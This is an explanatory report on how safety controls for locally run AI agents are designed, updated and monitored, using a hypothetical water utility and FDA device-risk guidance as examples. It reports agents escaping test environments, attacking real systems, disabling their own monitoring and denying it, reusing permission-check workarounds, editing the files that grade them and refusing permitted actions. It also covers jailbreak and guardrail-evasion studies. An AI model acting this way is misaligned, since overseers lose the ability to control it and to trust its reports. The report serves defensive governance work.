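# Governing updates to the safety controls of locally deployed AI agents

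## What safety controls on a local agent are and how they can be changed

A locally deployed AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools and runs on hardware its user or operator controls. The tools might let it run commands, edit files, query a database or change a pump's settings. The hardware might be a laptop, a hospital computer, a vehicle or an industrial gateway (a small computer that links a plant's machines to its wider network), with or without an internet connection. The operator is the organisation or person who runs the agent and is responsible for the machine.

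Such an agent normally works under safety controls, which are mechanisms that limit what it may do. The rules, lists and thresholds that the controls on one device enforce are its rule set, which has versions like other software. The publisher, which writes and signs new versions, may be the company that made the model, an equipment maker, a security firm or the operator's own engineers.

Safety rules need updates because people discover new dangers after an agent is deployed. Governing those updates means deciding who may change the rules on somebody else's machine, what evidence they need first, how quickly the change must arrive, and who can refuse it. Medical-device makers and industrial plants have dealt with similar questions about ordinary software for years. The practice is much newer for AI agents, and the answers depend largely on what kind of control is changing.

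### From the model's output to an action

In an agent, some of the text a language model produces is a structured request to call a particular tool with particular arguments. A separate program carries out the request. Because nothing on the machine changes until that program runs, engineers put a component called a mediator between the model and the program. The mediator compares each proposed action with the rule set and passes on only what the rules permit.

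*AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) describes an open-source mediator for agents on developers' own computers. Suppose a developer asks an agent to clear out old build files, and the model proposes a deletion command that is broader than necessary. AgentWall receives the command before it runs, because it sits between the agent and its tools as a proxy for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. A policy engine checks the type of action, the target folder, the wording of the command and, for network traffic, the destination. It returns "allow", "deny" or "ask", and on "ask" the developer sees the exact command and approves or rejects it. Another component runs the command only if it is allowed or approved, and a log records the proposal, the decision and the outcome.

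Aravind ran 14 scripted tool calls through AgentWall, and 13 produced the expected result. The exception was a deletion inside a temporary folder, which returned "deny" instead of "ask". The rule set banned deleting everything from the top of the file system, but the engine applied that ban to any path beginning with a slash, including the temporary folder's. The error was on the safe side, but it shows how easily a rule that looks right can do something its writer did not intend. The average decision took about a fifth of a millisecond, which is fast enough to check every action. The test exercised the rule engine, but it gives little evidence of how an agent behaves over a week of real work.

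Better evidence on that comes from office software. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, built a mediator that also filters what a tool sends back before the agent's model reads it. They tested agents with and without it on mock versions of Jira and ServiceNow, which companies use to track work. A trial counted as a failure if protected data reached the agent or appeared exactly in its answer, or if a forbidden change went through. Over a benchmark of 3,621 trials, the mediator cut the failure rate in the main comparison from 57.6% to 0.2%. It also reduced the share of requests the agents fulfilled from 79.1% to 60.9%, but the share of tasks they completed both usefully and safely rose by about 22 percentage points.

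Both mediators control only the actions that pass through them. If an agent can reach a database through a shell command as well as through the database tool, a rule on the database tool does not restrict the shell command. Millstone and colleagues state that their guarantees assume complete coverage, and Aravind lists incomplete coverage among AgentWall's limitations.

### Moving the mediator out of the agent's reach

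AgentWall runs as a program on the same machine as the agent, with its rules in a file in the user's home directory. A stricter design puts enforcement somewhere the agent cannot access. NVIDIA (2026) said in October that "an agent cannot govern itself." It had launched its Open Agent Safety Platform on 28 September 2026, after several leading AI labs reported that agents had broken out of their test environments and reached systems they should not have. At the launch, NVIDIA (2026) said that some of those agents had also misreported what they did.

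The platform combines hardware with an open-source software runtime. According to the runtime's product page, NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, each agent works inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment in which the core of the operating system (the kernel) restricts the files and network connections the agent can use. A supervisor outside the agent's workload checks outgoing requests against policy and holds the real passwords and keys, so the agent never has them. A management service sends policies to many sandboxes. A "policy prover" uses formal logic to check whether the permissions in a proposed policy stay within limits set by the operator. If they do not, it gives a human reviewer a concrete example of an action that would exceed those limits.

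The hardware half, Sentry, is optional. *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a watchdog on a separate processor, NVIDIA's BlueField-4, that can quarantine an agent within milliseconds. According to NVIDIA, BlueField runs in its own protected domain, so its monitoring and enforcement continue even if an attacker takes over the host computer. Mascellino reports that more than 100 organisations are working with the platform, and that the technology has users in energy and robotics whose systems can act in the physical world.

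The software half is the relevant one for most local agents, because NVIDIA builds BlueField into data-centre machines and a gateway in a pumping station will rarely include it. OpenShell runs on much smaller hardware. NVIDIA offers it for desktop PCs with its graphics cards, as part of a package for always-on assistants, and also supports its use on machines with no network connection.

### What it takes to change each kind of control

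Action rules are the easiest controls to change because each is a line or two of human-readable text. In one of Aravind's 14 tests, a new "deny" rule was added to AgentWall's policy file during a live session and blocked the next matching call without a restart.

Not every rule can change while the agent is working. NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies*, part of the OpenShell documentation, divides a policy into two parts. Network rules can change while the sandbox is running. The supervisor loads the new version and closes connections that began under the old one, so the agent cannot keep using a route that the update blocked. Rules about files and the agent's system privileges take effect when the sandbox starts, so changing them requires destroying the sandbox and creating a new one. This interrupts the agent's work, so someone has to decide when to do it.

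If OpenShell's management service detects a fault in an update, it discards the new policy and the old one stays in force. If only the supervisor detects the fault, the default is to refuse all new outgoing connections until a valid policy arrives. A bank might well keep this default. An operator who cares more about keeping the agent running, perhaps because it has to reach a plant's pumps, can choose to keep the last valid policy instead.

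Installing a rule does not always mean enforcing it. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices* lists "audit" as the default for rules on individual web requests, so the software logs violations but lets the requests through until the operator switches to "enforce". File restrictions require Linux kernel 5.13 or later. On older kernels, OpenShell by default starts the sandbox without these restrictions and raises a high-severity warning. Industrial computers often stay in service for many years, so a utility could install the same policy on two gateways and get file protection on only one. Operators can also change what a sandbox permits. When an operator approves an agent's request to reach a new address, OpenShell adds the approval to that sandbox's policy, where it stays until someone destroys the sandbox. A publisher may therefore know which version it sent out without knowing what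 each device now permits.

A second kind of control is the filter model, a separate AI model that classifies a request or an answer as acceptable or not. The traditional type learns the boundary from many labelled examples, so moving the boundary takes new examples, more training and a new model file for every device. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* presents a model that instead reads a written policy each time it classifies something, so developers can revise the policy without retraining the model. An update to this type of filter is nearly as small as an update to an action rule, but its effects are probably harder to predict. A path rule either matches or does not, whereas the effect of a new sentence in a policy depends on how the model interprets it, which developers can learn only by testing it on many cases.

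Developers also train the agent's own model to refuse certain requests without any outside check. These refusals are encoded in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so changing the refusals means changing the weights. A seven-billion-parameter model stored at four bits per parameter takes up about 3.5 gigabytes, which is a lot to send over a weak connection. A bigger difficulty is that changes to parameters are hard for humans to review and have diffuse effects on behaviour, as Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) observe in *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, so a fix for one danger may alter unrelated behaviour. Millstone and colleagues also cite evaluations in which a model's refusals in text did not reliably predict whether it would go on to make the forbidden tool call.

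A hardware interlock is a physical device that blocks an action whatever the software commands, such as a float switch that cuts the power to a pump when a tank is full. Changing an interlock requires a technician with tools, so neither a remote attacker nor a remote publisher can alter it over a network. An interlock also responds only to the physical condition its designer chose. A float switch that responds to water level cannot detect that an agent has deleted a log. Sentry falls between an interlock and a software control, since it runs on separate hardware but enforces policies that its owner can rewrite.

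The practical first response to an unforeseen danger is usually a new action rule or filter policy. New weights may follow months later. The rest of the update system is designed to deliver that rule or policy, which is a small text file, to the right devices intact and in time.

### Hashes, signatures and manifests

A hash is a short string of fixed length that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash, and with a modern formula nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A device can therefore check a file of any size by recomputing its hash and comparing it with the expected hash.

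A digital signature ties a file to a publisher. The publisher keeps a secret number, the private key, and uses it to compute the signature. Each device holds the matching public key, which can verify signatures but cannot create them. A successful check shows that someone with the private key signed this exact file, but not whether that person was the publisher or a thief.

A manifest is the signed description of an update. It lists every file with its hash, so one signature on the manifest covers the whole package. It also gives the version, the expiry date and the systems the update is compatible with.

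A rule set with a valid signature can still be out of date or badly written. An old rule set lacks the latest protections, which is why the manifest carries a version number and an expiry date. In tests by Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, signature and hash checks alone accepted six of nine attacks on updates. The policy prover can catch one class of bad rule, a permission that goes beyond the operator's limits, but it cannot determine whether those limits were sensible or whether a new prohibition will stop necessary work, so people have to read and test the rules.

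### What a device's connection allows

How an update reaches a device depends on the device's connection to outside networks. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis propose sorting deployments into five regimes, from cloud-connected to air-gapped, though their scheme is not an industry standard. They designed it for packages of reference documents that an offline assistant consults, but it also fits rule sets fairly well, because a rule set is also a small signed bundle of text.

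| Regime | Connection | Where the model runs | Updates the regime allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0, cloud-connected | Permanent broadband link | In the cloud, or partly there | Continuous, under the provider's management |
| C1, edge-assisted | Cloud within reach, but speed or privacy favours local work | On the device, with the cloud as a fallback | Frequent synchronisation |
| C2, offline-capable | Works offline and connects periodically | On the device | Scheduled synchronisation windows |
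| C3, disconnected with controlled updates | No routine two-way connection | On the device | Signed files over approved channels or media, including one-way links |
| C4, air-gapped | No physical connection to outside networks | On the device, with everything loaded in advance | Files that staff carry in by hand and verify before use |

The regimes also differ in whether the publisher can start an update (push) or the operator has to (pull). Push works well in C0 and C1. In C2, a push update has to wait for the next window. C3 is mostly pull, though a one-way link can deliver files without anyone asking for them. Push is impossible in C4 because nothing arrives unless the operator's staff bring it.

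Reducing a device's connectivity changes which risks matter most. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis expect data theft over the network to be the main threat in C0 and C1. In C3 and C4, the main risks are the update's supply chain, the memory stick that carries the update and the people with access to the machine. An air-gapped device is hard for an outsider to attack, but it is also the last to receive new protections.

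### The dilemma of the changeable rule set

An operator could freeze the rule set at installation, leaving no update channel to attack and no way for anyone outside the organisation to alter the rules. But a frozen rule set covers only the dangers known to the people who wrote it, while the agent keeps encountering new tools, instructions and kinds of request. When somebody discovers a harmful behaviour that the rules permit, every device with those rules continues to allow it.

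A rule set that an outside party can change has the opposite weakness, because whoever holds the publisher's signing key can decide what agents do at thousands of sites at once. The publisher might use that power for commercial ends or under government pressure, and anyone who steals the key gains the same power. A malicious update can cause harm without loosening any rule. For example, a rule that denies every command to a pump is formally a stricter safety control, but it prevents the agent from operating the pump.

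The design by Millstone and colleagues suggests a partial solution, in which the party responsible for the data sets the maximum permissions and each agent's separate policy can only narrow them. If an operator set the maximum and a publisher's updates could only narrow it, someone who stole the publisher's key could stop an agent from working but could not give it new powers. This would make an agent that summarises documents much safer, but it would help less where stopping the agent is itself dangerous.

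None of these controls can reliably stop an owner from removing it. Aravind does not claim that AgentWall withstands a malicious user with administrator access, or an attacker who already controls the host. A person with full control of a machine can delete the policy file, run the model under different software or pull out the card that Sentry runs on. A user who configures the runtime environment also chooses which controls run in it. Hardware that starts only approved software makes the controls harder to bypass, but many local machines do not have it. Governing updates therefore mainly helps operators who want their controls to work, since someone who downloads a model to misuse it will not install the updates. A hospital or utility, for example, is worried about mistakes, intruders and hurried staff, and most of its staff do not have administrator rights.

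### A water utility with 2,000 gateways

A hypothetical water utility runs 2,000 gateways in 40 plants. Each gateway hosts a maintenance agent that takes 500 actions a day, so the agents take a million actions a day in total. Of the gateways, 1,600 are online, 300 synchronise once a month and 100 receive updates only by hand. The online gateways run their agents locally and can reach the cloud, so they belong to C1. The monthly ones belong to C2. The remaining 100 are in C3 or C4, depending on whether any approved link reaches them.

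A technician at one plant tells the agent to silence an alarm that keeps repeating. The agent switches off the monitoring behind the alarm, which stops the noise but also any warning of the fault the alarm was there to report. The rule set allowed the agent to change monitoring settings because maintenance sometimes requires it, such as when a technician replaces a sensor. The warning was therefore lost without any component malfunctioning or anyone attacking the system.

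The details are made up, but this type of failure is a recognised concern. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which lists "safety-process bypasses" among the significant risks of bringing AI into the systems that run essential services.

The utility's publisher proposes an update that requires human approval for any change to monitoring. In a mediator like AgentWall, this changes an "allow" to an "ask", and the new text might be a few lines long. But an agent could switch off monitoring through the monitoring tool, by editing a configuration file, or by stopping a background service, and a rule that covers only the tool would miss the other two. Someone must also be available to answer the approval requests, including at night and at plants with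 no staff on site.

The online gateways could then receive the update the same day, while those that synchronise monthly may wait up to a month. The last 100 keep the old rule until somebody visits them to install the update.

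## How a fixed rule set goes out of date and how its keepers find out

The 100 gateways that wait for a visit keep the rules they had on installation day. Their protection can still weaken, because a rule's effect depends on the agent and its surroundings. *Context Scaling* (Qiu, 2026) describes a model as P_θ(d | c), the probability that it makes a decision d given a context c, where θ stands for the model's weights. Attackers can change the context by planting instructions in it. New tools and the agent's own stored notes also change the context, and replacing the model changes θ.

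### What changes around the rules

The clearest measurement of how new attacks make fixed defences outdated comes from chatbots. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get round a model's safety training, and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data and did not update it. Over nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. The researchers assumed that attackers did not know about the detector, so an attacker trying to defeat it could presumably do so sooner.

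Retraining the detector every week on its own verdicts, with no new human labels, cut the misses from 4% to 0.3%, with one false alarm per thousand harmless requests. The method works only while attacks change gradually, and it needs a steady supply of recent prompts, which a publisher cannot get from gateways that send it no data.

An agent can also gain abilities that nobody considered when writing its rules. In *Governable Individuals* (July 2026), Qin, Luan and colleagues point out that operators grant permissions once, at deployment, for the abilities the agent has then. They give the example of ASPIRE, an NVIDIA research system that writes new robot skills from records of its own attempts and keeps the ones that pass tests. ASPIRE raised its success rate on unfamiliar long tasks from 4% to 31% with no human involved. A rule set written before those skills existed might still apply to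 each step of a new skill, but nobody would have checked it against the skill as a whole.

Companies that host models replace them on their own schedules, so a model can change while its name stays the same. The model behind a C1 gateway's cloud fallback could therefore change without any action by the utility. Qin and colleagues tested whether an operator could catch such a swap with a fixed quiz. They put 24 multiple-choice questions about proper agent conduct to GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which come from different companies. Both models answered every question correctly in all three rounds, so their answers could not reveal a swap. Harder questions might have separated this pair, but any fixed quiz tests only the behaviour its questions cover. This is a gap in the checks, though the researchers know of no documented robotics incident that began with a silent swap.

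An agent's memory can change its behaviour even if the model stays the same. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compares two coding agents that find the same way around a permission check. One keeps nothing from the session, while the other saves the workaround as a reusable skill, which later tasks call without information about the original circumstances. The paper also cites a benchmark in which false memories of having permission led agents to take unauthorised actions. In both examples the weights are unchanged, so a hash of the model file would still match.

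As long as an agent cannot write to its rule set, its memory affects only what it proposes, and the mediator still checks every proposal. But the mediator will not stop a harmful action that the rules allow. The utility's old rules allow changes to monitoring, so if its agent stored a note that silencing a noisy alarm had pleased a technician, it could silence the alarm again at every opportunity.

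### How filter models cope with unfamiliar harm

Measurements are mixed on whether a filter model handles new dangers better than a written list. The model learns from examples and can generalise, but how well it handles a new danger depends a lot on what is new about it.

Young (2025) tested ten public filters on 1,445 prompts in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. The top scorer, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, correctly classified 91.0% of the prompts from public collections but only 33.8% of 145 newly written ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 points. Young suspects that the filters' training data included the public prompts, though the new prompts may also have been harder. Many of the new prompts presented familiar harms as business or research requests, so the result is better evidence about unfamiliar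 wording than about unfamiliar kinds of harm.

*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) tests this more directly. Its developers trained a small filter twice, once on a full public dataset and once without any examples of four randomly chosen topics. On three of those four topics, the second version did about as well as the first. *StepShield* (2026) reports a similar result for detectors that watch an agent's steps and try to intervene early. A language model acting as judge averaged 0.59 on the early-intervention score, and lost only 0.02 on average when its instructions had no examples of the category under test. A detector built from fixed text patterns averaged 0.26 and lost 0.07 on average, but 0.14 for attacks on the software supply chain.

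So a filter can often handle a new topic, but moving it from chat to agent work seems to reduce its accuracy much more. *HINTBench* (2026) covers agent runs that go wrong with no attacker involved. When filters judged unfinished runs, Qwen3Guard-8B (the leader in Young's ranking) and Google's ShieldGemma-9B each caught fewer than 2% of the unsafe ones. Two filters trained on agent behaviour caught 91–96%, but they also flagged many safe runs.

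A filter's confidence also becomes unreliable, which matters because many systems use it to decide whether to block an action, allow it or ask a person. *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) measured calibration error, the average gap between how confident a filter is and how often it is right. A filter that is 90% confident but right 60% of the time is off by 30 points. Every public filter in the study had an error above 30 points on at least one unfamiliar format, such as an agent's activity log or a policy written by the user.

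Their fairly small remedy was to rewrite each of 1,000 safety cases in up to five formats, from a single prompt to a log of several agents working together, and retrain a filter of 0.6 billion parameters, small enough for modest local hardware. On three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats, its F1 score (a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms) rose by 45 points on average and its calibration error fell by 35. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) suggest a way to avoid replacing the whole filter each time. They found that it is hard for a single model to cover 15 categories of harm, because each needs a different boundary. Their system sends each input to specialist filters, and a publisher can add another when a new threat appears.

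Retraining may not fix some dangers. *OSGuard* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer in situations where the machine's state makes an ordinary action harmful. Without a filter, the agent completed 62.2% of tasks safely and 37.8% unsafely. The best filter, which had judged individual actions with 79.9% accuracy in a simpler test, reduced unsafe completions only modestly here and did not raise the share of tasks completed safely. The utility's alarm is the same kind of problem, because whether it is safe to switch off monitoring depends on what a technician is doing to the sensor at the time, and the command does not contain that information.

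### Whether a taught rule extends itself

A rule set would need fewer updates if a model could absorb a rule and apply it to dangers nobody had listed. Qin and colleagues tested this on three small open models. *Governed Individuation* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), a companion report, gives the full design. In each scenario a robot chose among physical actions, some of them forbidden. The researchers recorded which actions a gate had refused in one group of scenarios. The model wrote itself a one-sentence general rule from those records alone, then consulted it in scenarios whose forbidden actions had names it had not seen.

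The table shows the share of cases in which each model proposed a forbidden action. For the "shuffled records" column, the researchers kept the same refused actions but attached the reasons to the wrong tasks. If the models were learning a specific rule, shuffling should have stopped them from learning it.

| Model | No rule | Model's own rule | Hand-written rule | Shuffled records | Rule from another kind of danger |
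|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 34% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43% | 26% | 29% | 22% | 29% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 55% | 43% | 43% | 28% | 43% |

Shuffling made no difference for Mistral and improved the results for the other two. With only seven new tasks per model, none of the differences between the first two columns is statistically significant. The pattern did not hold throughout a second version, which used software decisions instead of robot actions. In that version, Mistral's own rule cut its forbidden proposals from 14% to zero, and the shuffled records did not help.

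A further test added permitted actions that looked like forbidden ones, such as reading a public settings file instead of a secret one. Mistral's own rule reduced its violations from 86% to 11%, but the model also needlessly declined 26% of the permitted actions. A general instruction to be careful caused no needless refusals. For the other two models, the specific rule and the general instruction had indistinguishable effects. Qin and colleagues had predicted that the specific rule would do better, but they report that the prediction failed and that the models had learned caution.

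GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash committed no violations and refused nothing that was permitted, with or without a rule. That is encouraging about stronger models, but the test was too easy to show whether teaching them a rule has any effect. An operator who relies on the model's judgement depends on behaviour that its developer trained and could change in the next version. It is safer to keep the rule in the mediator and treat the model's caution as extra protection.

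### Permit lists and forbid lists

A forbid list blocks only the actions it names, while a permit list blocks everything except the actions it names. An action that nobody has thought of is therefore blocked only by the permit list. Each new danger makes a forbid list less safe. The same is true of a detector that recognises known attacks, since its training examples are in effect a long forbid list. A permit list mostly gets less useful over time. When the utility buys a new make of pump, an agent with a permit list cannot touch it until somebody adds an entry.

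The wording of a rule also affects how long it lasts. Qin and colleagues tested four monitors against the same 32 attempts to reach four kinds of protected file by increasingly indirect routes. A monitor based on a list of forbidden names and stated intentions let 75% through. One that searched the request for forbidden text let 50% through, and one that worked out in advance which file the request pointed to let 25% through. A tracer that checked which file actually opened stopped all 32.

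All four monitors protected the same files, so the gain came from describing the forbidden effect instead of its name. New ways to disguise a request keep appearing, but the list of files worth protecting changes slowly. The perfect score should be discounted somewhat because the same team wrote the attacks and the monitors, and built the tracer after some of those attacks had beaten the earlier designs. The tracer also followed only files opened within one process. Covering other programs the agent starts would require tracing at the operating system level.

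A strict list interferes less when the work is predictable. Office agents fulfilled noticeably fewer requests when they ran behind Millstone and colleagues' mediator. In one of Qin and colleagues' coding tasks, by contrast, an agent reached the proper solution in 12 of 12 runs with a gate and 9 of 12 without it, because the gate blocked a shortcut and the permitted actions were enough to do the job. Maintenance of known pumps is probably closer to the coding task. A general assistant on a laptop gets requests that no list-writer could foresee, so a strict list would block a lot of legitimate work. Its owner would then be tempted to approve everything, and the list would protect very little if they did.

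### Two permitted actions that leak a password

Even a strict permit list can need a safety update when an agent gains a new tool. Suppose that the utility's agent may read the gateway's settings, which include a database password, and has no way to send anything outside the plant. Later the operator adds a tool that sends fault reports to the pump maker. Each permission is reasonable on its own, but together they let the agent read the password and include it in a report, perhaps because it followed a hidden instruction in a document or was trying to be thorough.

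Qin and colleagues use this pattern, reading a secret and then sending data, to show why checking actions one at a time cannot work. In simplified notation, let e(A) be the set of effects of an action A, such as reading a secret or using the network, and let C be the set of effects the operator allows. The gate passes A if e(A) ⊆ C. If e(A) and e(B) are both subsets of C, so is their union, e(A) ∪ e(B). Checking the union therefore never makes the gate refuse a pair of actions that it would pass separately.

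They define the effect of doing A and then B as e(A) ∪ e(B) ∪ i(A, B). The last term contains any effects that arise only from the combination, here secret data leaving the machine. If C does not include that effect, the gate refuses the sequence even though it would allow each action alone.

A rule set with such a term would have caught the leak without an update, but only if its author had anticipated secrets leaving through the network and had a way to track them. Combinations of actions grow quickly in number, since an agent with 40 permitted actions has 1,560 ordered pairs of different actions and a forty-first action adds 80 more, even without counting longer sequences. Qin and colleagues also note that no method can determine the effects of every possible program in advance, so the guarantee holds only for restricted sets of actions whose effects a monitor can follow.

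The claim is nearly true for an agent with a few fixed tools, no network access and a memory that its operator wipes after each task. Such an agent might run safely on the same list for years. The claim is false for the utility, where new equipment keeps adding tools and where one permitted action, switching off monitoring, was dangerous in some circumstances. A permit list there would need fewer urgent safety updates than a forbid list, but more routine ones to keep the agent useful.

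### Learning about dangers from silent devices

A publisher can write a new rule only after learning that the old ones have failed. Devices in C3 and C4 have no routine way to report anything, and many operators of connected machines would not allow reporting, so the publisher has to learn about failures in other ways.

In the simplest case, a person notices a problem and reports it to the publisher. A useful report includes the instruction, the agent's actions, the mediator's decisions and the versions of the model, tools and rule set. The privacy risk can be low because the operator chooses what to send, although an unedited log may contain staff names, patient details or a map of the plant's network. The main weakness is that somebody has to notice the problem. A silenced alarm, for example, goes unnoticed until the fault behind it causes damage, which could take months.

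Operators may also prefer to keep embarrassing failures to themselves. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an evaluator's catalogue, includes 24 incidents from public sources and only two that companies shared anonymously. Anthropic's own reports on its models supplied 21 of the 24. The compilers say that public accounts often contain too little information to grade an incident properly. Medical-device makers and hospitals have organisations for sharing such reports. The law also sets reporting deadlines for some suppliers and operators.

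With the operator's consent, a device could instead produce a short summary, such as weekly counts of each type of action and each decision. Staff at an air-gapped plant could read the summary, then take it off site on the same trip that brings in an update. The choice of what to count matters. A count of monitoring changes that nobody reversed within a day would have revealed the alarm problem, but a count of blocked actions would not, because the mediator allowed that action. Even counts can expose people, since "four overrides on Tuesday night" identifies the technician at a plant with one person on the night shift. The publisher may want logs as well. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends removing personal details from them, but that also removes some of the context an investigator needs.

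A publisher can avoid using operators' data by running its own test fleet of devices with the same agent, tools and rules but invented plant data. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar case at OpenAI, in which limited internal use of a model for long-running tasks produced failures that tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring from what it had learned, and restored limited access.

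A test fleet finds only the failures that its tasks provoke, and failure rates can differ greatly between tasks. Qin and colleagues let two small models write code without a gate and kept telling them that their work was failing. On tasks they could solve, the models rarely or never touched the file that graded them, but each model tried to edit that file in all 12 runs of its hardest task. If a fleet had left out that task, the agent would have seemed well behaved.

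Outside researchers don't compromise operators' privacy if they work with public or invented data, but they can be slow. Piet and colleagues published in April 2025 about attacks from 2023. They would have preferred to measure detectors on model providers' real traffic, but privacy restrictions prevented this. A researcher who finds a hole in a particular rule set can be much quicker if the publisher makes the rules available and responds to reports. Publishing the details before devices have the fix also tells attackers about the hole.

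### What AI developers disclosed in 2026

Model developers run large numbers of agents and keep central records, so they may see a failure long before anyone at a plant does. Their 2026 disclosures give some idea of how long a warning takes to reach others.

In July, OpenAI models undergoing cybersecurity tests broke into a production system at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By the end of the month, the incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, had an entry on the breach, *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026). The monitor is easy to search, but it works from news coverage and so adds little that a publisher could not get from the press. In late August, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) gave a fuller account. It describes a training run in which agents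 increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when the proper tools were missing or broken, and sometimes earned rewards for it. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that OpenAI conceded that early signs "could have triggered an earlier response".

The company therefore had evidence weeks before the event, but outsiders got the useful detail roughly four to eight weeks after it. That detail is valuable to a publisher of local rules because broken tools are common in a pumping station, and a test fleet could easily include an agent with a failed database connection.

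Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that some of its models had also gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, and the company had reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation records. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* covers the far larger search that followed, and reports that one model uploaded a malicious software package and another attacked a real company's website in four runs. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out a cyberattack.

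Four cases in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million. At that rate, an operator whose agents produced 20,000 transcripts a day would wait more than 16 years for a single case. These cases were misconfigured security tests, so the rate does not carry over to a water utility, but it shows why an operator cannot expect to find rare failures in its own logs. Anthropic could search on that scale because it held the transcripts. Doing the same for local agents would require collecting records of almost everything they do in one place, which would remove a main reason for running them locally.

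*Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that Anthropic added after the incidents. It detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A local mediator could do most of this too.

The October cases are the most relevant to the alarm example. OpenAI reported that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while working on tasks and that one of them later denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). The tasks were routine coding, and the cause was still unknown when Zorz wrote *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026). OpenAI did not count the incidents among its most severe (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System*, 2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI agents disable internal safety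 mechanisms* (2026) dates them to October and was published on the 21st, so if that date is right, the public learned of them within three weeks.

An agent that can switch off monitoring can deprive an operator of the evidence needed for a report, and its own account of what happened may be false. The mediator should therefore write the log and keep it where the agent cannot reach it. Even then, a lack of reports from a plant is weak evidence that its agents are behaving well.

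In the utility's case, the technician eventually notices that the alarm page is blank, and the operator sends the publisher the log. The publisher gives its test fleet the same instruction and reproduces the failure in several runs. It still does not know how many of the 2,000 gateways have monitoring switched off, or for how long.

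## Ranking a new danger and setting a deadline, as the FDA does for medical devices

The utility's publisher has to decide how urgent the silenced-alarm failure is. If it treats every report as an emergency, it will send out badly tested rules and operators will start to ignore its warnings, but leaving every fix for the next scheduled release will leave some dangers unfixed for weeks too long. In 2016, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a method that medical-device makers can use to make this decision.

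The FDA's *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016) covers devices already on sale or in use, from hospital analysers to phone apps that work as medical devices. It is guidance, so its recommendations are binding only where they restate a law. A maker rates how easily someone could exploit a flaw and how much harm a patient could suffer, then uses both ratings to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

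### Rating the flaw and the harm

The process starts with any information that a device has or might have a security flaw. This information can come from complaints, the maker's own tests, outside researchers, software suppliers or warnings in another industry.

The maker then rates exploitability. The FDA accepts that the probability of an attack is often very difficult to estimate. When data are missing, conventional risk management assumes a reasonable worst case or sets the probability to one. The FDA permits both approaches but suggests using a scoring system instead, such as the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns the answers to standard questions about a flaw into a number from 0 to 10. The questions include whether an attacker must touch the device or can reach it over a network, how complicated the attack is, whether it requires an account, and whether working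 attack code exists. Other questions concern damage to data and computers, which may matter little to a patient, so the FDA advises makers to consider carefully how to weight each factor.

The FDA offers a five-level severity scale from ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices. The last column below, which is not in the FDA's text, adapts the scale to the water utility.

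| Level | Harm to a patient | Possible equivalent at a water utility |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Inconvenience or temporary discomfort | A short drop in water pressure |
| Minor | Temporary injury that needs no professional treatment | Mild skin irritation from too much chlorine |
| Serious | Injury that needs professional treatment | Stomach illness that sends people to a doctor |
| Critical | Permanent impairment or life-threatening injury | A worker badly hurt by a chlorine leak |
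| Catastrophic | Death | Deaths from contaminated water or a gas leak |

The maker can then place the flaw on a grid with exploitability on one axis and severity on the other. A flaw that is hard to exploit and could do little harm is a controlled risk, meaning the remaining risk to patients is acceptably low. One that is easy to exploit and could do severe harm is an uncontrolled risk. Flaws in the middle of the grid are harder to classify, but the FDA still recommends that the maker label each one controlled or uncontrolled, following its own documented process.

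How dangerous a flaw is depends heavily on what the device is for. The FDA uses the term "essential performance" for a clinical function whose loss or degradation would create an unacceptable risk. A flaw that affects the dose an insulin pump delivers is therefore likely to rank as more dangerous than one that affects a thermometer's reading. The maker also considers existing protections, including compensating controls, which are safeguards that users add outside the device's design, such as taking it off the hospital network. Users often rely on these controls only until a fix is ready, but the FDA accepts that in some circumstances one can be a long-term solution.

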